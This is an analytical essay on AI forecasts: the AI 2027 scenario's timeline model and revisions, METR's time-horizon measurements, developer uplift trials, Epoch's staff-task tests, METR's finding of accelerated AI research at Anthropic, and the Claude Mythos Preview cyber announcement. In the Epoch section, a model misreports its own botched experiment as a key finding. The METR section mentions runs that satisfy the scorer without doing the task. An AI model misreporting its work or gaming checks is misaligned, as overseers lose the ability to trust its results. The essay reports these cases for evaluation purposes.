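As *n* grows, 0.9<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon 45 months after it begins, whatever its starting point.

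If ten years of work is 20,000 hours, going from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks takes about 16.3 doublings, which the curve completes in 37 months. If today's best AI could only manage tasks of 15 *nanoseconds*, making it 60 billion times worse, it would need about 52 doublings, and the curve would complete them in just under 45 months. The superhuman coder would be delayed by only eight months. If doublings took a constant 4.5 months, the delay would be more than thirteen years.

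The forecast date hardly depends on how good AI is today. It depends much more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If each takes 5 percent less instead, AI reaches tasks that involve ten years of work in 51 months rather than 37. AI 2027 gave no range of uncertainty for the 10 percent figure and offered little evidence for it.

The idea behind the curve has some basis. If AI systems eventually become able to do tasks of any length, their time horizon will at some point have to grow faster than any regular doubling, and AI 2027 used the curve only up to the level of a superhuman coder. But this argument supports only some kind of acceleration at some time, not the specific assumption of 10 percent per doubling starting in 2025.

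The authors conceded several of the physicist's points. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and in July 2025 they reported that changes to the forecast had moved its median a year and a half later. They also admitted that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical result of their model, and replaced it in December. The graph had made the scenario look considerably more aggressive than the calculation behind it. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), actual time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph.

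They did not concede that the faults undermined their dates. In a comment under *AI 2027* on the Alignment Forum, they wrote that they had formed their views and mostly finished writing before the best-known graph of time horizons came out. Lifland had also set his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he suspected the model had faults nobody had found. This was good judgement, but it means that some readers were impressed by a model that one of its makers only partly trusted.

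By August 2026 the authors were calling the weaknesses of this method "huge". They now give the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed for full automation at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028.

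This is easier to follow than the old model, and present abilities now affect the answer as they should. But nobody knows the present uplift very well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a study by the research group METR, as roughly the lowest possible value, while a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. Replacing 2 with 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and using 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

### Changes of mind, and how newspapers reported them

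The authors have revised their dates several times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
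| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo moved his forecast date for AGI about two and a half years later, so the expected wait was longer than when the scenario came out. A sceptic could reasonably have seen the old pattern in which AI is always a few years away.

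In April 2026, however, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

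The main reason was that coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected over the previous three to five months. Part of Kokotajlo's change was a matter of judgement. A new Anthropic model had impressed him, so he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needed from three years to one. In August they moved their dates slightly earlier again.

Newspapers covered the delay badly. In January 2026 the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and the business magazine *Inc.* ran stories saying that the expert who had predicted doom was postponing it. According to the authors, the three newspapers compared the old mode with a figure from a new model that used median settings. This comparison produces an apparent delay even if the forecast has not changed, since in the table of invented probabilities the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. The three newspapers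 also treated the default result on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings.

The *Inc.* article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team spends that month trying to train Agent-3 to be honest. Superintelligence arrives in December, and people die in only one of the two endings. The article then reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034.

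Lifland and his colleagues wrote to each publication. One of them reported, in a comment under a forum copy of the clarification, that only one publication had replied and that it denied anything was wrong with its article. The group accepted part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

### How the predictions have fared

The authors compare how far a quantity has moved with how far it moves by the same date in the scenario. A score of 65 percent means events are moving about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

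| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a benchmark of real software repairs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Lead over the next American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
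| China merges its AI research into one national effort | Begins in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

In February 2026 they put the overall pace for 2025 at roughly 65 percent. They preferred to average within each category first, because seven of their fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging all fifteen directly gives 75 percent. By August they estimated 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

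People grading their own predictions deserve some suspicion, but an outsider got a similar figure. Johannes Haus, a consultant, broke the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and until late 2026 estimated progress at about 70 percent of what it projected, according to Newsroom America's summary of the *MIT Technology Review* article.

The revenue figure for September 2026 is Anthropic's and comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). "Annualised" means the current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company's annualised revenue is well above what it earns in the whole year. This is why the scenario also has a lower figure, $35 billion, for OpenBrain's revenue over all of 2026. The scenario's forecast of annualised revenue was much too low, even though critics had called the scenario fan fiction.

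AI 2027 also depicted AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This is the step that matters most, and in February 2026 the team graded progress towards it as behind pace. Lifland explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the team now thinks AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had believed. That is a better excuse than slow progress, but it still means the team overestimated how far the feedback loop had got when it wrote the story.

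The political and social predictions have been the least accurate. Most of what the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", describes has not happened. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security can resist organised cybercriminals by then, but the authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level. They call their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest predictive error, though they wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure it.

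Events have therefore supported much of what *AI 2027* predicted by extending existing trends. They have not yet tested its more famous prediction, a dramatic speedup in AI research. The scenario's superhuman coder doesn't arrive until March 2027. If progress runs at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the authors calculate, the slightly easier milestone of an automated coder would come in mid-2027. If research does not speed up dramatically after that, the rest of the scenario will be wrong despite its good record for 2025 and 2026.

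### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

*AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's second scenario of this kind. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story ending in 2026. He later reviewed it in an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander assessed it when he introduced *AI 2027*, and someone outside the project evaluated it on the forum LessWrong.

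In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked the claims in December 2026 and found that the technical ones had held up but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly had not. Kokotajlo had predicted that programs which continue a piece of text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while working, and then agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and he called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. He also made a correct political prediction, that the US would impose sweeping controls on exports of AI chips.

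This is a remarkable record for 2021 and a good reason to take his technical forecasts seriously. It is weaker evidence about the later chapters of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote that he had intended to continue the 2021 story to AGI and beyond, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The record covers years in which extending trends worked well, and nobody has graded his forecasts of a world where AI does most of the research. The later chapters also depend heavily on decisions by presidents, spies and the Chinese government, the area where both scenarios have been weakest.

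### Citrini's economic scenario

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which it presented as a thought exercise. In the scenario, AI eliminates white-collar jobs, the stock market falls by 38 percent and India's economy is ruined, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *A Citrini research blows the AI-doomsday bugle, crashes the market*. Bordoloi thinks the piece is packed with "glaring omissions".

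Citrini has a more direct financial interest than the AI Futures Project. It sells research to subscribers and runs a model portfolio. Its *State of the Themes* (2026) reports that the portfolio has returned over two and a half times as much as the main American share index since May 2023. Such a firm gains from attention, and can gain from a fall in prices if it has bet on one. These incentives don't show that the scenario is wrong, and nobody can check its main events before 2028.

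Bordoloi's headline says that the essay crashed the market. That is a strong claim for an opinion column, because share prices fall for many reasons at once. Supporting it would require showing that shares in the companies threatened in the scenario fell further than those of similar companies, and that no other news that day explained the difference. Any damage had passed by November, when Citrini was telling its subscribers that stocks were no longer cheap and investors were no longer gloomy.

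### Whether the word "scenario" helped

The "scenario" label on *AI 2027* was effective only when journalists repeated it. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the document a "detailed fictional scenario" about what could happen. But the *New York Times* ran Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". *Inc.* later left out that the scenario was conditional and gave a month for the end of the world.

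This is foreshortening, and most of the blame belongs to the people who wrote those headlines. But the authors made it easier. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy", so reporters could reasonably call the result a forecast. They also put the date in the title and the qualifications in boxes and footnotes, which fails the test of keeping the "if" wherever the "then" appears. Readers could easily misread the title *AI 2040* too, because 2040 is when the authors want superintelligence to arrive, not when they expect it.

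A fall in share prices after Citrini's essay would not by itself show that investors had ignored the label, because investors who understood that they were reading a scenario could still have had a reason to sell. If the essay made them think a 38 percent crash was two percentage points more likely than before, it would be reasonable for them to pay about 0.02 × 38 = 0.76 percent less for shares in general, and considerably less for shares in the companies that would suffer most.

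## The METR time-horizon graph: a measured trend and its extrapolation

Two weeks before *AI 2027* came out, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, published the best-known graph of time horizons. Each point stands for one AI model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon at a 50 percent success rate on the vertical axis. The vertical scale is logarithmic, and the points lie close to a rising straight line.

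Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The points on the graph show how past models performed, mostly on programming tasks. People often share the graph to suggest that AI could soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but that conclusion requires several more inferences.

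### How METR places a model on the graph

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and records their times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.

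It then runs the model six times on each task, with software tools, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = logistic(b × (log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

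Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. If h is one hour and b is 0.6, the model succeeds on 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80 percent, the logistic function has to equal 0.8, which happens when x = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. So

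b × (log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t<sub>80</sub>) = 1.386, and therefore t<sub>80</sub> = h × 2<sup>−1.386/b</sup>.

If b is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour has an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, reported about the same ratio for real models.

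At a 99 percent success rate, the horizon in this example would be 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. But a company that wants to leave an AI system unsupervised needs to know the system's horizon at a success rate close to 99 percent.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, including tasks at its 50 percent horizon. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

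### What METR measured in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows results for four of the models that METR measured both ways, with confidence intervals in brackets.

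| Model | Horizon on the old tasks, in minutes | Horizon on the new tasks, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent with METR's new tasks, although the model hadn't changed. A horizon describes a model's performance on a particular collection of tasks, and METR admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new tasks also made the trend steeper, because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose.

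The intervals are wide, especially at the top. Opus 4.5 might have had a horizon of three hours or of twelve. Either is far above GPT-4's, so the uncertainty about each model doesn't put the growth in doubt.

### Where measurement becomes forecast

If the horizon doubles every D months, after m months it is 2<sup>m/D</sup> times as long. Starting from one hour, 24 months of growth gives about 11 hours (a day and a half of work) if the doubling time is seven months, and 64 hours (eight days of work) if it is four. METR's estimates of the doubling time differ by more than these two do, depending on the starting year.

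| Models included | Doubling time | What one hour becomes after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 48 hours (23 to 113) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 300 hours |

All three rows describe the past correctly, as far as METR could measure it. Extending any of them two years into the future is a forecast, and the result varies more than twentyfold depending on the row.

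So far the slow version of the trend, with a doubling every seven months, has done worst. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, it predicts a best horizon of about 146 minutes nine months later. Opus 4.5 was released at that point, and even the low end of the interval for its horizon is 170 minutes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would have a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

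The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now marks every horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A point that high on the graph looks like the others, but it rests mostly on assuming that the fitted curve keeps its shape where there are hardly any tasks, so here too a reader can mistake a forecast for a measurement.

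The last step in the extrapolation is from METR's tasks to paid work. Kwa and colleagues made this step conditional, writing that if their results generalise to real software tasks, the trend predicts AI that can automate many month-long software tasks within five years. A month is about 167 working hours, so reaching that from one hour in early 2025 takes 7.4 doublings. The time horizon would reach a month in mid-2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the summer of 2027 if each takes four.

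That sentence states its condition alongside its conclusion, and readers can check both. *METR Time Horizons*, a reader's commentary on the January revision, uses the same trend to reach a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence. That estimate requires two more assumptions, neither of which anyone has measured, about how long a time horizon such a system would need and whether programming is representative of all other tasks.

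### Objections to the graph

METR says the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. The most common mistake is to read it as how long a model can work alone. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article, introduces METR as a group that tests "how long" AI systems can handle hard tasks autonomously. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Stringing short tasks together doesn't produce a long horizon either, since 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks.

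Critics also complain that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR agrees, but reports similar exponential growth in other fields, with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The speed of growth may vary too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. In these fields a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones.

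The scoring is a more serious problem, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success, and most jobs have neither. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. The people METR times are also new to each task. Someone who knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so METR compares the models to a new hire or a freelance contractor. METR's announcement of the graph (2025) said that the best models couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

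Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 help separate the graph's weak parts from its strong ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. GPT-4 was at the bottom of this easy stretch in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past the top of it in early 2025, so some of the growth between them probably required little improvement in ability. Above 30 minutes the usual assumption holds fairly well, so the easy stretch doesn't explain the growth since then.

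The other reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. This difference is expected, because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the line would move up without changing slope. The slope would be affected if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

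Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from the graph with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI agents doing the companies' own work. At 80 percent success, the horizon extrapolated from METR's data was 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times that on Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. This is strong evidence that an agent with a horizon of several days on METR's tasks can't necessarily do several days of real research.

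It is weaker evidence about speed. Naam writes that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. But OpenAI also reported that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If success on those tasks falls off with length as steeply as in the example above (b = 0.6), that improvement equals about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every four months. This is only a rough check, because the steepness on OpenAI's tasks could be quite different and researchers may have been giving the agents harder work by October. But it suggests that the time horizon on real work can be far below METR's line and still be rising about as fast.

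METR has since tried to build a broader test by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the title that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

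Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the change and said the results didn't surprise him. The same summary wrongly gives the doubling time in the original graph as four months, when it was seven. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023, so a reader who relied on the summary would think that progress had not sped up.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

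The graph shows how models perform when working alone on test tasks. In early 2025 METR also ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected people working on their own projects. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source software they already maintained, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they used AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

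The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval about 2 to 39 percent).

This is consistent with the graph, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at the time. The programmers had worked on their projects for years, so a model that knew no more about the code than a new hire couldn't help them much. The code it wrote had to meet the projects' unwritten standards as well as pass a test. And when a model succeeds half the time, someone has to check which attempts worked.

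Because METR assigned the tasks at random, the trial is better evidence of cause and effect than anything else in this section. It didn't cover beginners, unfamiliar code or later models, and sixteen people is a small group. A critic who cites the slowdown today without mentioning that the models date from early 2025 makes the mistake Bowman found in papers on language models.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. The second result matches Kokotajlo's rough minimum for uplift, 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

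METR thought these estimates were too low. Many programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, leaving those on which AI mattered least. The design that gave the clearest answer in 2025 became hard to use within a year because it needs people who are willing to work without AI.

The most lasting result is that the programmers were wrong about whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just done. This is a good reason to distrust any survey in which staff say how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) gave little weight to such a survey in Anthropic's report on the risks of its models, partly because such answers are hard to calibrate.

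### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. It gives them regular staff tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by hand against the standard it applies to people. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

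They describe 65 percent as a failed task, and their examples support this. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text allowance, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employer would rather have no experiment than one with that mistake in it, and someone competent has to check the whole experiment to find it.

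Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, a 17-point difference in the quality of actual work. Yet the two are roughly level on Epoch's own index, which combines benchmark scores.

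The headline result sounds worse for AI than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. When a test drops the tasks models can do, they will tend to fail all the rest. Bowman complained of a similar effect in tests made from a model's own mistakes. Epoch's scores are still informative, though, because nobody chose the remaining tasks to make a particular model fail.

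Hand grading catches problems that METR's automatic scoring misses, such as a chart too cluttered to read. But it is slow, so the test covers only a few kinds of work at one unusual organisation, and two rounds are not enough to establish a trend. The scores also do not measure how much time a draft graded at 82 percent would save the person who has to finish it.

### METR's assessment of progress inside Anthropic

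The most important question for *AI 2027* is whether AI is speeding up AI research. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR interview its staff and examine about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the increase.

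Anthropic's unreleased models made a large difference to this estimate. They made it much less plausible that progress had been steady apart from a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos Preview. One could have argued that from the public models alone. Anyone who tracks only public models, as METR's graph does, may therefore notice an acceleration some months late.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The finding therefore does badly under the definition of hype based on whether outsiders can inspect the evidence. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. But the finding is more credible because METR saw the data, was allowed to disclose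 that Anthropic had made redactions, and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models.

Anthropic's August statement about its research speed was true but left people with too low an estimate, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public and might have been suspected of wanting to look fast. It said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of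 catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The multiplier in *AI 2027* excludes the half of progress that comes from bigger computers, so the result has to be converted before the two can be compared. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.5. That corresponds to a multiplier of 2, since (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5. The scenario's multiplier for the end of 2026 is 1.9. The ends of METR's range correspond to multipliers of 1.3 and 3, so the estimate is consistent with progress being on the scenario's schedule or well behind it.

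Mowshowitz goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human help, possibly less than a year away. METR's finding covers the recent past and tasks with clear instructions. For the extrapolation to hold, AI would also have to become good at deciding which experiments are worth running, which is close to what the models did worst in METR's and Epoch's November tests.

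## Claude Mythos Preview: a safety warning read as advertising

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too dangerous to release. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Many people took the warning for a sales pitch, but Anthropic had made claims about what the model could already do, and outsiders have since tested several of them.

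### Criti-hype

The word "criti-hype" comes from a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel was criticising academics and journalists who believed a company's boasts and turned them into warnings. Someone who warns that social media can control people's minds, for example, is repeating what the platforms tell their advertisers. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) uses the word for critics' worries about AI models working too well when many still fail at basic tasks.

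Other people now use it to accuse the companies themselves. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied it to predictions of ruin from people who are selling something. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Jones's charge of insincerity is much harder to establish than Vinsel's complaint about credulity, which one can check by testing the technology.

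Jones's main examples are an Anthropic researcher who resigned out of fear that AI would wipe out humanity, and a senior colleague who put the chance of that happening within about ten years at 10 percent. Jones says that neither had evidence and that journalists repeated the round numbers without asking for any, so the public can't tell whether a new "catastrophe" is real or a share sale is coming.

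The complaint about journalists is fair, but someone who resigns is unlikely to be promoting their employer. Jones also concedes that AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and worries that constant exaggeration will stop people from taking such risks seriously. That is a good objection to vague warnings, but the essay doesn't discuss the Mythos warning, which was much more specific.

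An essay in Undark suggests that AI companies draw attention to hypothetical threats because doing so costs them far less than dealing with the harm they do now. That motive explains only warnings that cost the companies little.

### GPT-2 in 2019

According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, no major developer had held back a model as too dangerous for the public since OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, and OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. In February OpenAI published only a small version. It released larger ones over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

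OpenAI had said it was unsure how dangerous GPT-2 was, and waiting nine months did little harm, though some researchers had called the delay a publicity stunt. The warning is best described as too early, since GPT-2 looks feeble now and its longer texts soon became incoherent. But the worry was sound in general, because spammers and propagandists now use much better models to produce their material.

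One early warning is weak evidence about a different kind of model seven years later. The danger is also easier to check this time, because a programmer can usually establish whether a security flaw exists, while nobody in 2019 could measure how much harm a convincing paragraph would do.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, made several claims that need separate verdicts:

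- Mythos Preview was a leap beyond earlier models, both at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and at exploiting them.
- AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at these tasks.
- Mythos Preview had turned up serious vulnerabilities by the thousand, and no major operating system or web browser was free of them.
- Similar abilities would soon spread to other developers and users.
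- The consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected defenders: eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but said it wanted customers to use models of this class widely once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous uses.

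Outsiders could check very little of this at first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing them would have helped attackers. For some flaws, they published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April.

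The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision not to release the model a "terrifying warning sign". In a passage that Newport quotes in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Friedman added that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system, which Anthropic had not claimed. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

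Others were unimpressed. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else" and that many colleagues thought the model was pretty much what they had expected. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the secrecy. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that the company was in effect asking people to trust it and that reporters had repeated its claims uncritically.

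Gary Marcus, who had dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, was milder about Mythos. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but he praised Anthropic's restraint and said that even an unreliable model might wreak havoc. The post's harshest phrase, that Anthropic was planting seeds in "the hype garden", came from an unnamed friend who works in cybersecurity. The friend accepted some of the results but wanted to know the test conditions and how much people had helped the model.

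### Simulated attacks on networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access and could answer some of this. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

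The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

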